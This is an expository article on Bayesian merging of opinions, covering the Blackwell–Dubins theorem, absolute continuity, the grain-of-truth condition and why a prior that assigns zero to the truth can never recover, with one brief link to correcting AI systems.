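# Bayesian merging of opinions and priors that exclude the truth

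## Bayesian updating and the hope that evidence overrides the prior

Merging of opinions is the process by which two people who start with different beliefs come to hold nearly the same beliefs after seeing the same evidence. The theory concerns idealised Bayesian learners, human or machine, who assign a probability to each hypothesis they take seriously and revise those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. A learner's probabilities before taking account of the evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Its hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the prior gives any weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two main elements of the formal apparatus: the laws of probability, which constrain degrees of belief at any one time, and conditionalization, the rule for changing them. Under that rule,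 the learner's new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for the hypothesis given what it has now observed.

Whether opinions merge depends on what each learner treated as possible at the start. Two learners with very different priors can end up with practically the same opinions, but a learner that gave the truth probability zero will never raise that probability by updating, however much evidence it sees. The example of a single coin shows both.

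### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take a coin that is either fair or weighted so as to land heads 70% of the time, with no third possibility. A learner's odds for the weighted coin are its probability for "weighted" divided by its probability for "fair". Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed tosses if the coin is weighted, divided by their probability if it is fair. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The posterior for "weighted" is P(tosses | weighted) × P(weighted) / P(tosses), and the posterior for "fair" has the same form. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(tosses) and leaves the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

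A head is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable from the weighted coin as from the fair one, so every head multiplies the odds that the coin is weighted by 1.4. Every tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Suppose ten tosses give seven heads and three tails. The likelihood ratio is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.28, whatever the order of the tosses. A learner that began at even odds now has odds of 2.28 to 1, a probability of 69.5%. A learner that began at 1 to 9 now has odds of about 0.25 to 1, a probability of 20%, and still thinks the coin is probably fair.

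If the tosses go on coming up heads 70% of the time, the probabilities for "weighted" develop like this:

| Prior probability | After 10 tosses | After 100 tosses | After 200 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.5% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 99.76% | over 99.9999% |
| one in a million | about 2 in a million | 0.37% | 93% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row stays at zero because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. In the first two rows, the odds of the learner that started at 50% are nine times those of the learner that started at 10%, both before the first toss and after the two-hundredth, because both learners have multiplied their odds by the same number. Their disagreement, measured as a ratio of odds, therefore never shrinks. The gap between their probabilities does shrink, since odds of 14 million to one and odds of 1.6 million to one both amount to near certainty,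 and results about merging concern this gap.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the pace of learning easy to calculate. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, called the logarithm of the odds "plausibility" and measured the amount of evidence by the gain in plausibility. In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.336 to the log odds for "weighted" and a tail subtracts 0.511. If the coin really is weighted, the average gain per toss is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two coins, which is the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over a rival. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution is true, so if the coin is fair, "fair" gains about 0.087 per toss over "weighted".

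By this calculation, a learner that starts at a thousand to one against the weighted coin needs about 84 tosses, on average, to reach even odds, and one that starts at a million to one needs about 168. Squaring the initial odds only doubles the number of tosses, so even a very low prior can be corrected with relatively few. No number of tosses can correct a prior of zero, because zero has no finite logarithm.

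### Probabilities over whole data streams

Claims about the long run need probabilities for more than ten or two hundred tosses. A data stream is the endless sequence of observations that the learners share. For the coin, it is an infinite list of heads and tails, and anyone sees only a finite opening of it. A learner's prior over hypotheses fixes a probability for every such opening. For example, the learner at even odds gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.37. The philosopher Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, recalls the standard mathematical fact that a consistent set of probabilities for finite openings extends in exactly one way to events about the entire stream, such as "the proportion of heads settles down to 70%". Each learner can therefore be represented by a single probability measure over streams (a measure,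 for short), and the question of merging becomes whether two such measures approach each other once both learners have conditioned on the same opening.

A null event is an event to which a given measure assigns zero. Under the fair coin, any particular opening of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Each infinite stream is therefore a null event, including the one that actually occurs, so a null event can occur. A null event can also be large in some senses. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, use the example of the strong law of large numbers, which says that the proportion of heads from a fair coin tends to one half with probability one. The streams that break this law form a null event, yet there are as many of them as there are streams that obey it.

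"Almost surely" means with probability one, according to a stated measure. For example, the proportion of heads almost surely tends to 50% under the fair coin and to 70% under the weighted coin. Each of these events has probability one under one coin and probability zero under the other. When a theorem states that something will happen almost surely, it is therefore important to first check whose probability it refers to.

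The total variation distance between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* notes that the distance lies between 0, for identical measures, and 1, for measures that concentrate on separate sets of outcomes. For one toss of the two coins the distance is 0.2, the difference between 70% and 50% for heads. For ten tosses it is about 0.48, and the event with the largest difference is seven or more heads, which has a probability of 65% under the weighted coin and 17% under the fair one. For the whole stream it is 1, because the long-run proportion of heads identifies the coin with probability 1.

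In practice, how fast two learners appear to agree depends on which events are compared. In QuantEcon's main example, the learners consider every possible bias between 0 and 1. A sceptic starts with a probability of 1/9 that the first toss lands heads, and an optimist with 8/9. The lecture simulates 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. By the end, the two learners' probabilities for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their probabilities for the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99. They can still disagree noticeably about finer matters, such as whether the long-run share of heads lies above or below 64%.

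### The charge of arbitrariness and Savage's reply

A long dispute about where priors come from makes this more than a technical matter. The learners in the coin example share a likelihood ratio, because they agree on what "fair" and "weighted" imply for a toss, but they have different priors. The economist John Maynard Keynes held that evidence supports a conclusion to one objectively right degree, so a person in similar circumstances with a different degree of belief would be wrong. Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* sets out this view in order to attack it. Later objective Bayesians, such as Edwin Jaynes, tried to identify the rationally permissible priors from symmetry or known frequencies. The subjective Bayesians Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey instead maintained, in Zaffora Blando's summary, that rationality requires only that a prior be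 coherent.

Savage explained coherence in terms of betting in a 1959 London lecture, which opens Savage, Bartlett and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). A person's probability for an event reflects the odds that he would barely be willing to offer on it, and he is coherent if he would not accept any combination of bets that is sure to lose. Coherence is a weak requirement. In an example that Cisewski and colleagues call old and tired, someone who thinks every morning that the world will very probably end that afternoon is still coherent. The founders knew this and accepted it. Suppes (2007), in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, quotes de Finetti comparing the study of probabilities to logic, which checks deductions but not the truth of the premises. He also quotes Savage's view that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of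 confidence in the same proposition.

Critics objected that if the conclusion depends on the prior, and almost any prior is allowed, then the conclusion looks like a matter of taste. They did not object to Bayes' rule itself, as the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* illustrates with a medical example. A positive test result is 95/2 times as probable in an infected person as in a healthy one, and one person in a thousand has the infection. The rule gives posterior odds of infection of about 0.048, a probability below 5%. Nobody disputes this result, because the prior is a measured frequency, but there is no such frequency for a hypothesis like "smoking causes cancer".

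Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972) that the prior stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Cisewski and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind his result. There are finitely many investigators and a finite list of rival hypotheses, one of them true. No investigator gives any hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They all observe the same growing random sample, and they agree on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. Then, with probability approaching one, every investigator's posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis, which yields both certainty about the truth and consensus among the investigators.

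The coin example shows why the result holds. A learner's log odds are its prior log odds plus a sum of contributions from the tosses. If the coin is weighted, the law of large numbers implies that this sum grows by about 0.082 per toss on average, while the prior's contribution stays fixed, so the sum eventually outweighs the prior. With more than two hypotheses, the same argument applies to the truth against each rival. Because the list is finite, the true hypothesis eventually becomes more probable than every rival.

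In a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that the approximate merging of divergent opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". On this account, a community reaches objectivity by sharing evidence, and its members need not start with a correct prior. Suppes was just as confident in *A Bayesian Approach to the Paradoxes of Confirmation* (1966), where he wrote that the particular form of the prior "is not a crucial matter", since a well-designed experiment will swamp the differences. He mentioned, without formulating it, a very general theorem that for any two priors from a large class, and for a broad class of experiments, enough observations bring the posteriors as close together as one likes. How far this result applies depends heavily on which priors and experiments those classes include. Edwards, Lindman and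 Savage also hedged, writing that opinions will "ordinarily" come together in this way.

The statistician R. A. Fisher drew the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. He argued in 1934 that if large samples make the prior irrelevant, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone, with no prior. Savage thought this a mistake, and the table of coin probabilities supports him. Convergence is not uniform, meaning that no fixed number of tosses brings every learner into agreement. After a hundred tosses, the learner that began at 10% is all but certain that the coin is weighted, while the learner that began at one in a million still gives this a probability of less than half a percent. For any body of evidence, there is some coherent prior that it hardly changes. This defeats Fisher's argument, but it also limits Savage's reply to the critics. He could promise them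 eventual agreement, but not agreement by the time a decision has to be made, unless their priors were moderate to begin with.

The reply also depends on the likelihoods. In the lecture printed in Savage and colleagues, Savage remarked that the probability of the data given a hypothesis tends to look objective because everyone concerned accepts the same model, but that the model is also an expression of opinion, and often a rough one. Suppose a group of scientists has agreed to treat fifteen measurements as draws from a normal distribution. If the largest is as far from the second largest as the second largest is from the smallest, they will start to talk about a spurious observation, so they must have had doubts about the model all along. Savage warned strongly against taking such models literally. A Bayesian who did so would assign zero probability to the model being wrong, and no outlier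 could raise that probability.

By 2007, Suppes had come to think that the founders had neglected a simpler point, that some people have better priors than others. An experienced experimental physicist will have a better prior about a physics experiment than a distinguished professor of English literature, and one can check this by comparing their records. So priors are not merely matters of taste, even before there is enough evidence to override them. This partly answers the charge that priors are arbitrary, but it doesn't help when nobody has a record to compare.

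Savage's condition that no one hold an extreme opinion also cannot be met when the learners consider whole data streams. As Cisewski and colleagues note, there are uncountably many streams, so no learner can give every possible event a positive probability. The natural substitute is to require that the learners agree about which events have probability zero. Under that condition, the merging theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 guarantees consensus.

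Under exactly what conditions does shared evidence bring learners' opinions together, and what happens to a learner that does not meet them? These questions matter for an AI system that is being corrected by its overseers, the people entitled to correct it. The system may be in the position of Savage's investigators, or its first concept of corrigibility, the disposition to accept and assist those corrections, may leave out the concept its overseers intend.

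## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), Blackwell and Dubins compared two learners' probabilities for whole data streams instead of using Savage's finite list of hypotheses. They required only that one learner not rule out anything the other thinks possible. The observations can depend on one another in any way, and the learners do not have to agree on a model of how the data arise.

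### Absolute continuity

Let P and Q be probability measures over data streams, and let the same letters name the learners who hold them. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q assigns probability zero to every event to which P assigns probability zero. Zaffora Blando describes this as Q being at least as dogmatic as P, since Q excludes everything that P excludes and perhaps more. If the condition holds in both directions, the measures are mutually absolutely continuous, and the learners have the same null events, though they may still disagree widely about the probabilities of other events.

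In an exercise from QuantEcon's lecture, the condition holds in only one direction. A narrow learner treats every bias (probability of heads) of a coin between 0 and 1/2 as equally likely and rules out higher ones, while a broad learner treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The narrow learner's probability for an event is never more than twice the broad learner's, so any event with probability zero for the broad learner also has probability zero for the narrow one. The converse is false, because the broad learner gives probability 1/2 to the long-run share of heads exceeding one half, and the narrow learner gives this probability zero.

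Many pairs of learners satisfy the condition in both directions. A learner's probability for an event is the average of the event's probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. If every weight is positive, the average is zero only if the event has probability zero under every hypothesis. Two learners who put positive weight on every hypothesis in the same list, finite or countably infinite, therefore assign probability zero to the same events, however different their weights. Savage's investigators are a special case. The same reasoning applies to two learners whose prior densities are positive at every bias between 0 and 1.

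However, the theorem requires more than agreement about which finite sequences of observations are possible. A learner who is certain that a coin is fair and a learner who is certain that it lands heads 70% of the time both give positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses. Zaffora Blando calls this weaker agreement local absolute continuity. But the two learners fail the full condition as badly as possible, because each gives probability zero to the long-run proportion of heads that the other is certain of.

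### The theorem and its two readings

After n observations, each learner has a conditional probability for every event in the rest of the stream. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the two learners' conditional probabilities. The theorem is:

*If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ tends to 0, Q-almost surely.*

This is strong merging because dₙ is the largest disagreement about any event, including events that no finite number of observations can settle, such as whether the long-run proportion of heads is 1/2.

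The theorem guarantees merging only Q-almost surely, so the learner with prior P need not be certain of it. In the example of the narrow and broad learners, dₙ always equals the broad learner's current probability that the bias exceeds one half, which starts at 0.5. The narrow learner, Q, is certain that dₙ will fall to zero. The broad learner, P, thinks dₙ is equally likely to fall to zero or rise to 1, and it rises to 1 if the coin favours heads. For both learners to be certain of merging, P and Q must be mutually absolutely continuous, so that the theorem also applies with P and Q exchanged. Zaffora Blando notes that Schervish and Seidenfeld extended such results to more than two learners in 1990.

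Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that the theorem has a second interpretation, in which Q is the process that generates the data and P is the only learner. If the learner's prior does not exclude the truth, meaning that it gives probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero, then with true probability one the learner's forecasts of the whole future become accurate. On the first interpretation, the theorem instead gives consensus with probability one according to the learners themselves, which is the starting point of an objection by the philosopher Gordon Belot.

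### The proof

The proof tracks the likelihood ratio between the two learners, Zₙ, which is Q's probability for the first n observations divided by P's. Suppose P starts at even odds between the fair coin and the 70% coin, and Q is certain of the 70% coin. Then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, because P gives half its weight to Q's hypothesis.

*The ratio converges.* Suppose that P's probability for heads on the next toss is p and Q's is q. A head multiplies the ratio by q/p, and a tail multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The expected multiplier under P is therefore p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1, so the ratio's expected next value equals its present value. This makes the ratio a martingale under P. A martingale that never goes below zero cannot swing forever between two fixed levels, because a gambler who kept buying at the lower level and selling at the higher one would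 make an unlimited expected profit from a fair game. Doob's martingale convergence theorem makes this argument precise and shows that the ratio converges to a finite limit Z, P-almost surely. It also converges Q-almost surely, because Q assigns probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P.

Absolute continuity also ensures that Z is a genuine likelihood ratio for the entire stream. This means that Q's probability for any event A is the average of Z over the streams in A, with the streams weighted by P:

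Q(A) = E_P[Z × 1_A]

Here E_P is the expectation under P, and 1_A is 1 on the streams in A and 0 elsewhere.

*The limit is positive under Q.* Let A be the event that Z = 0. The formula then gives Q(Z = 0) = 0, because the quantity it averages is zero throughout A. P may still give this event a high probability. In the illustration, Z is 2 if the long-run proportion of heads is 70% and 0 if it is 50%, and each has probability one half under P.

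*The distance is a ratio whose numerator vanishes.* After n observations, Q's probability for each possible continuation is P's probability multiplied by Z/Zₙ, the part of the likelihood ratio that is still to come. The total variation distance is half the average amount by which this factor departs from 1, so:

dₙ = E_P[|Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations] / (2Zₙ)

The numerator is the expected distance, under P, that the likelihood ratio will move from its present value. The denominator tends to 2Z, which is positive under Q, so we only need to show that the numerator tends to zero.

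The convergence of Zₙ to Z is not enough on its own to prove this, because a few improbable streams with enormous values of Z can still make an average large. QuantEcon's proof handles these streams by splitting Z at a cap M. The capped part is bounded and its conditional expectations converge, so its expected movement under P shrinks to zero. The excess above the cap contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M. Since Z is finite on almost every stream, a high enough cap leaves no excess, and the numerator tends to zero. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, gives a shorter argument for this step. Both learners become certain that the ratio will not end up noticeably below its current value. Its expected change under P is zero, so its expected upward movement must also be small. Nielsen also credits Gaifman and Snir with an independent proof of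 the theorem in 1982.

In the illustration, Zₙ is twice P's posterior probability for the 70% coin. After seven heads in ten tosses, this posterior is 69.5%, so Zₙ is 1.39. The formula gives a distance of 0.305, which is P's posterior probability for the fair coin. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the distance is about 0.0003. If the coin is really fair, the numerator and denominator both shrink to zero and the distance rises to 1, but this has probability zero under Q.

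The formula also shows that the learners merge if the likelihood ratio stops changing, even if it does not approach 1. One learner may have forecast the past far worse than the other, as long as it is no longer falling further behind.

The distance can grow from one step to the next, even on average. Another QuantEcon example has five possible outcomes. P gives each a probability of 0.2, while Q gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The learners then find out whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, P gives each of them a probability of 0.5, while Q gives the second a probability of 1, and the distance rises to 0.5. Otherwise the distance falls to 0.17. The expected distance after this observation is 0.30 under P and 0.23 under Q, so both learners expect to disagree more than they do now. A further observation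 reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement. Growing disagreement over a short period is therefore no evidence that two learners will never merge.

### The sceptic and the optimist

All of these quantities can be calculated for the two learners in QuantEcon's simulation. A learner with a Beta(a, b) prior over a coin's bias forecasts as if they had already seen a heads and b tails, so after k heads in n tosses their probability for heads is (a + k)/(a + b + n). The sceptic's prior is Beta(1, 8) and the optimist's is Beta(8, 1), so their first forecasts are 0.11 and 0.89. Both prior densities are positive at every bias between 0 and 1, so the measures are mutually absolutely continuous, and both learners are certain at the start that their opinions will merge.

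After 600 tosses, the distance between the learners' probabilities for the whole future had fallen only to 0.23. The whole future reveals the coin's bias through the long-run proportion of heads, so this distance equals the distance between their posterior distributions for the bias.

The means of the two posteriors differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the posteriors also become narrower. For a coin of bias p, each has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. How much two bell curves overlap depends on the gap between their means measured in standard deviations, and this falls only as 1/√n. After 600 tosses, the means are about 0.0115 apart and the standard deviation is about 0.0195, so the curves are still more than half a standard deviation apart. For a bias of 0.65, a normal approximation gives a distance of about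 5.85/√n. Halving the distance takes about four times as many tosses:

| Tosses of a 65% coin | Gap between forecasts of the next toss | Average distance for the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

Merging was much faster with only two hypotheses, and the distance was 0.0003 after 100 tosses. The biases of those two coins differ by a fixed amount, so the evidence against the wrong one grows in proportion to the number of tosses. The sceptic and the optimist consider a continuum of biases, some of which are always too close to the true one to be distinguished from it by the tosses so far, and the two learners weight these biases differently.

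The likelihood ratio in this example tends to ((1 − p)/p)⁷, where p is the long-run proportion of heads. For p = 0.65, the sceptic's probability for the observed tosses settles at about 1/76 of the optimist's, because the sceptic made worse forecasts early on. Once the ratio has settled, the two learners make nearly identical forecasts.

Strictly speaking, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to the simulated stream. QuantEcon fixed the coin's bias at 0.65, but both learners spread their priors continuously over the possible biases, so both give probability zero to the long-run proportion of heads being exactly 0.65. The theorem guarantees merging only "almost surely" according to the learners' priors, so the guarantee does not cover a stream from this probability-zero event. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why the learners merge anyway. For a fixed bias p, it implies that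 as the number of tosses n grows, each learner's posterior comes close, in total variation, to a normal distribution centred on the observed proportion of heads, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Since both posteriors approach the same distribution, they also approach each other.

In a second simulation, QuantEcon drew the bias from the sceptic's own prior, so the theorem applies to these streams. Across 80 streams, the average distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. By then the distance had fallen below 0.3 on 68% of the streams. The five slowest streams all came from coins with a bias below 0.004, which land heads less than once in 250 tosses on average. The optimist's prior density is so low there that the optimist needs many tosses to give such biases much weight. Like Savage's result, the theorem puts no bound on how long agreement takes.

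### Why the condition is essentially necessary

Absolute continuity can be weakened very little if strong merging is to hold. Pomatto and colleagues call the condition "(essentially) necessary". They prove that if P gives positive probability to every finite opening of the stream, and P merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had observed a converse to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in 1994.

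Nielsen proves the converse in a few lines. Suppose that P gives some event probability zero and Q gives it a positive probability ε. No observation will move P's probability away from zero. Q's probability changes as data arrive, but its expected value under Q stays at ε. Under Q, the expected distance between the two learners' probabilities is therefore at least ε at every future date. If merging were certain under Q, this expected distance would have to go to zero. The argument also shows that Q can give merging a probability of at most 1 − ε. For example, if P excludes something to which Q gives a 10% probability, Q must also give at least a 10% probability to the two never merging.

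The word "essentially" covers a technicality. If P gave zero probability to an opening that then occurred, Bayes' rule would not define P's new probabilities. One could stipulate that they agree with Q's, but the agreement would then come from the stipulation, not the evidence.

Small disagreements can also violate absolute continuity if they add up. QuantEcon describes an endless series of independent measurements with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. One learner is certain that every measurement has mean 0, and the other is certain that the mth measurement has mean 2/m, so their disagreement fades. Their measures are mutually absolutely continuous, and after 100 measurements the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is about 0.08. If the second learner instead expects a mean of 2/√m, the disagreement still fades, but that distance stays at 1.

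The two cases differ because the sum of the squared gaps between the means is finite for 2/m and infinite for 2/√m. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 implies that, for independent observations of this kind, the two measures either share all their null events or concentrate on entirely separate sets of streams. In the 2/√m case, the learners' forecasts of the next few measurements still converge, which is called weak merging. A weaker condition is therefore enough for agreement about only the near future.

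### A grain of truth is enough

Absolute continuity refers to every event in an infinite future, so it may look impossible to check. There is a simple way to guarantee it, which is to give the truth itself some positive prior weight. Let T be the true process, and suppose that the learner's prior is a mixture

P = wT + (1 − w)R

where w is greater than zero and R stands for everything else that the learner considers. If P(A) = 0 for some event A, then wT(A) + (1 − w)R(A) = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero, and since w is positive, T(A) = 0. Every event that the learner excludes therefore has true probability zero. By the theorem, the learner's forecasts merge with the truth, with true probability one.

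The weight w is a grain of truth. The derivation works for any positive w and any R, so the rest of the prior can be arbitrarily bad. Another way to see why this works is that the learner's probability for any initial segment of the stream is at least w times the true probability. If w is one in a million, the learner's probability for what it has seen never falls below a millionth of the true one. If the learner's forecasts stayed noticeably worse than the true probabilities, the ratio of the learner's probability to the true one would keep shrinking and eventually fall below w, which the bound rules out.

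A smaller grain of truth slows the learner down. The distance between its forecasts and the truth is at most the posterior probability it still gives the alternatives. In the two-coin example, a learner that starts with a prior probability of one in a million on the 70% coin still gives the fair coin 99.6% after 100 tosses, and its distance from the truth is also 0.996. After 200 tosses, the distance is about 0.07.

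The corollary concerns forecasts and does not imply that the learner will identify the true hypothesis. Suppose a learner splits its prior between a coin with a 70% chance of heads on every toss and a coin that is fair for the first ten tosses and has a 70% chance of heads on every toss after that. The two hypotheses make identical predictions after the tenth toss, so no later observation can change their relative odds. The learner may never find out which is true, even though its forecasts match the true probabilities from then on.

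Merging does not require a grain of truth either. The optimist merges with the sceptic, even though the optimist's prior is not a mixture that includes the sceptic's. If it were, the likelihood ratio ((1 − p)/p)⁷ could not exceed 1/w, where w is the weight on the sceptic's prior, but the ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero.

### What the theorem assumes

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns learners who have different priors but see the same evidence, and who still have their early observations when they make later ones. In Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, by contrast, people have the same prior but different private information. Aumann showed that their posterior probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem only covers events that the stream of observations would eventually settle, so learners can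 go on disagreeing about something that leaves no trace in the observations.

Both learners must also update by conditioning their original priors on everything they have seen. The theorem does not cover a learner that updates by another rule or replaces its prior partway through.

Countable additivity is the easiest assumption to overlook. It requires that the probability that one of a countably infinite collection of mutually exclusive events occurs equal the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite collections, so it allows a learner to be certain that one event in a countably infinite collection will occur while giving each event probability zero. Pomatto and colleagues note that Savage's axioms for rational belief permit such probabilities.

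They also construct an example in which even a large grain of truth does not help. The data are zeros and ones, and under the true process, ones keep appearing forever. A learner gives probability one half to this process and one half to the hypothesis that the process will at some point switch to producing only zeros. Under the second hypothesis, it gives probability zero to each particular date for the switch. At any given time, the learner is therefore sure that any switch still lies in the future. Everything it has observed is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so its odds between them never change. Its probability that ones will keep appearing forever stays at one half, while the true probability is 1.

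This could not happen with countable additivity, because the learner would have to put positive probability on particular dates, and evidence that the switch had not yet come would then count against the hypothesis. So Savage's hope that evidence would override the prior depends, for strong merging, on countable additivity, which his axioms do not include. Countable additivity is sufficient for the theorem, but Pomatto and colleagues show that some merely finitely additive probabilities also merge.

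Their main results show that the distinction matters for testing forecasters. Suppose a tester wants to pass honest experts with high probability and expose ignorant ones. If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, an ignorant expert can pass almost as reliably as an honest one, whatever the data turn out to be, by drawing an announcement at random from a suitable distribution. If the tester accepts only opinions that merge with every opinion absolutely continuous with respect to them, there is a test that ignorant experts cannot manipulate in this way.

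### Computable learners and uncertain evidence

No actual learner can work with arbitrary measures over infinite streams, so Zaffora Blando considers learners whose probability for every finite opening of a stream is computable. She also replaces agreement about null events with agreement about which streams are random. A stream is algorithmically random relative to a given measure if it satisfies every statistical law of a certain class that a computer could in principle specify. For the fair coin, one such law is that the proportion of heads tends to one half. A random stream has these long-run regularities even though its individual tosses are unpredictable. Two learners who agree about which streams are random therefore expect the same long-run regularities in the data.

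Zaffora Blando shows that if every stream that is random for Q is also random for P, then P merges with Q. The result holds for all the main definitions of randomness except the weakest, weak 1-randomness, which does not require the proportion of heads from a fair coin to tend to one half. Wherever the result holds, this agreement about randomness implies absolute continuity, so it does not extend merging to any learners whom the original theorem leaves out. For several of the definitions, agreement is a strictly stronger condition than absolute continuity. Her result interprets the theorem's condition, for computable learners, as a shared belief about how uniform nature is.

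Another extension concerns uncertain evidence. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the probability of "green" rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the new probability of any other event is 0.7 times its old probability given "green", plus 0.3 times its old probability given "not green". Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the new probability of "green" is 1.

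With Jeffrey's rule, what it means for two learners to share evidence is no longer obvious. Suppose a second person initially gave "green" a probability of 0.6. If sharing the evidence means ending up with the same probability for "green", this person also moves to 0.7. If it means multiplying the odds by the same factor, the person moves to about 0.89. Nielsen reports that in 2015 Simon Huttegger found conditions under which learners who use Jeffrey's rule merge, and a class of cases in which their disagreement persists.

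## What it means for a prior to exclude the truth

### Why updating never raises a zero

Jeffrey's rule relaxes the demand that evidence be certain, but it offers no way back from a probability of zero, and neither does ordinary conditioning. A hypothesis H is always at least as probable as the conjunction "H and E", so if P(H) = 0, then for any evidence E of positive probability

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E) = 0.

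Under Jeffrey's rule, the new probability of H is a weighted average of P(H | E) and P(H | not E). Both are zero, so the average is zero whatever the weights.

Conditioning can create a zero, however. Suppose a learner gives probability 1/3 to a coin having heads on both sides and 2/3 to its being fair. Three heads in a row raise the first probability to 80%. A single tail then reduces it to zero, and no later run of heads can raise it again, even if the "tail" was really a head that someone misread. The probability would have stayed above zero if the learner's model had allowed for misreadings from the start. A learner can therefore rule out the truth even if its prior gave the truth a high probability, because its likelihoods treated a possible observation as impossible.

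The one-line proof requires E to have positive probability. A continuous measurement violates this condition, since each exact reading has probability zero beforehand, yet one of them occurs. The hypothesis that the temperature has the particular value displayed can then go from probability zero to one. But if the learner can name a hypothesis H in advance and gives it prior probability zero, the learner's prior also gives probability zero to any evidence that would raise it. This is because the prior for H equals the average of the possible posteriors for H. Probabilities cannot be negative, so if that average is zero, the posterior is almost surely zero.

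### The price of a tiny prior

In the first coin example, a learner that gave the 70% coin a prior probability of one in a million, with the fair coin as the only rival, needed about 168 tosses on average to reach even odds. A prior of one in a trillion takes about 336 tosses, and one in 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 2,800. The actual number varies by chance, typically by about 60 tosses in the first case and 85 in the second. Going from even odds to 99% takes another 56 tosses.

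These waiting times depend heavily on the alternative. If the alternative to the 70% coin is a 69% coin, the average gain per toss falls from 0.082 nats (units of natural logarithm) to 0.000235, and a learner that starts by giving the 70% coin a one-in-a-million chance needs about 59,000 tosses to reach even odds. During that wait, however, the learner's forecasts are off by at most one percentage point. A bound on total loss accounts for both the length of the wait and the size of the error.

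A learner with a grain of truth w never gives the observations less than w times their true probability, so the logarithm of the true probability divided by the learner's is at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term per observation, each measuring how much better the true distribution forecast that observation than the learner did. Averaged over what might happen, each term becomes the KL divergence of the learner's next forecast from the true one. If that divergence is the loss on a single forecast, then

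total expected forecasting loss ≤ ln(1/w),

however long the stream runs. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states this for any countable collection of hypotheses, with no assumption that the observations are independent. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists other ways to score a single forecast, including the squared difference between the probabilities.

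The bound is 13.8 nats over the infinite future for a prior of one in a million, and 27.6 for one in a trillion. At w = 0 it is infinite, so there is no guarantee. The bound is on the average loss, but Hutter also reports a limit on the chance of large losses for a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance. Its total has probability at most e^(−c/2) of exceeding ln(1/w) by more than c, which is less than 1% for c = 10.

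The same bound limits the loss from bad decisions. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and always guesses heads will, on average, guess wrong 300,000 times in a million tosses. By Hutter's inequality, a learner that gives this hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million will, on average, guess wrong at most about 305,800 times, whatever other hypotheses its prior includes.

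If the truth is a deterministic sequence, a simple count bounds the learner's mistakes, as Jan Leike explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Suppose the learner always guesses the outcome it thinks most likely. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability cannot fall below w, the prior weight on the truth. If w is one in a million, the learner can therefore make at most 19 mistakes.

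### When the exact truth has probability zero

By this standard, a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias looks hopeless. It gives probability zero to every exact bias, including 0.5, so ln(1/w) is infinite. Yet it learns to forecast a fair coin perfectly well. After k heads in n tosses, its probability for heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

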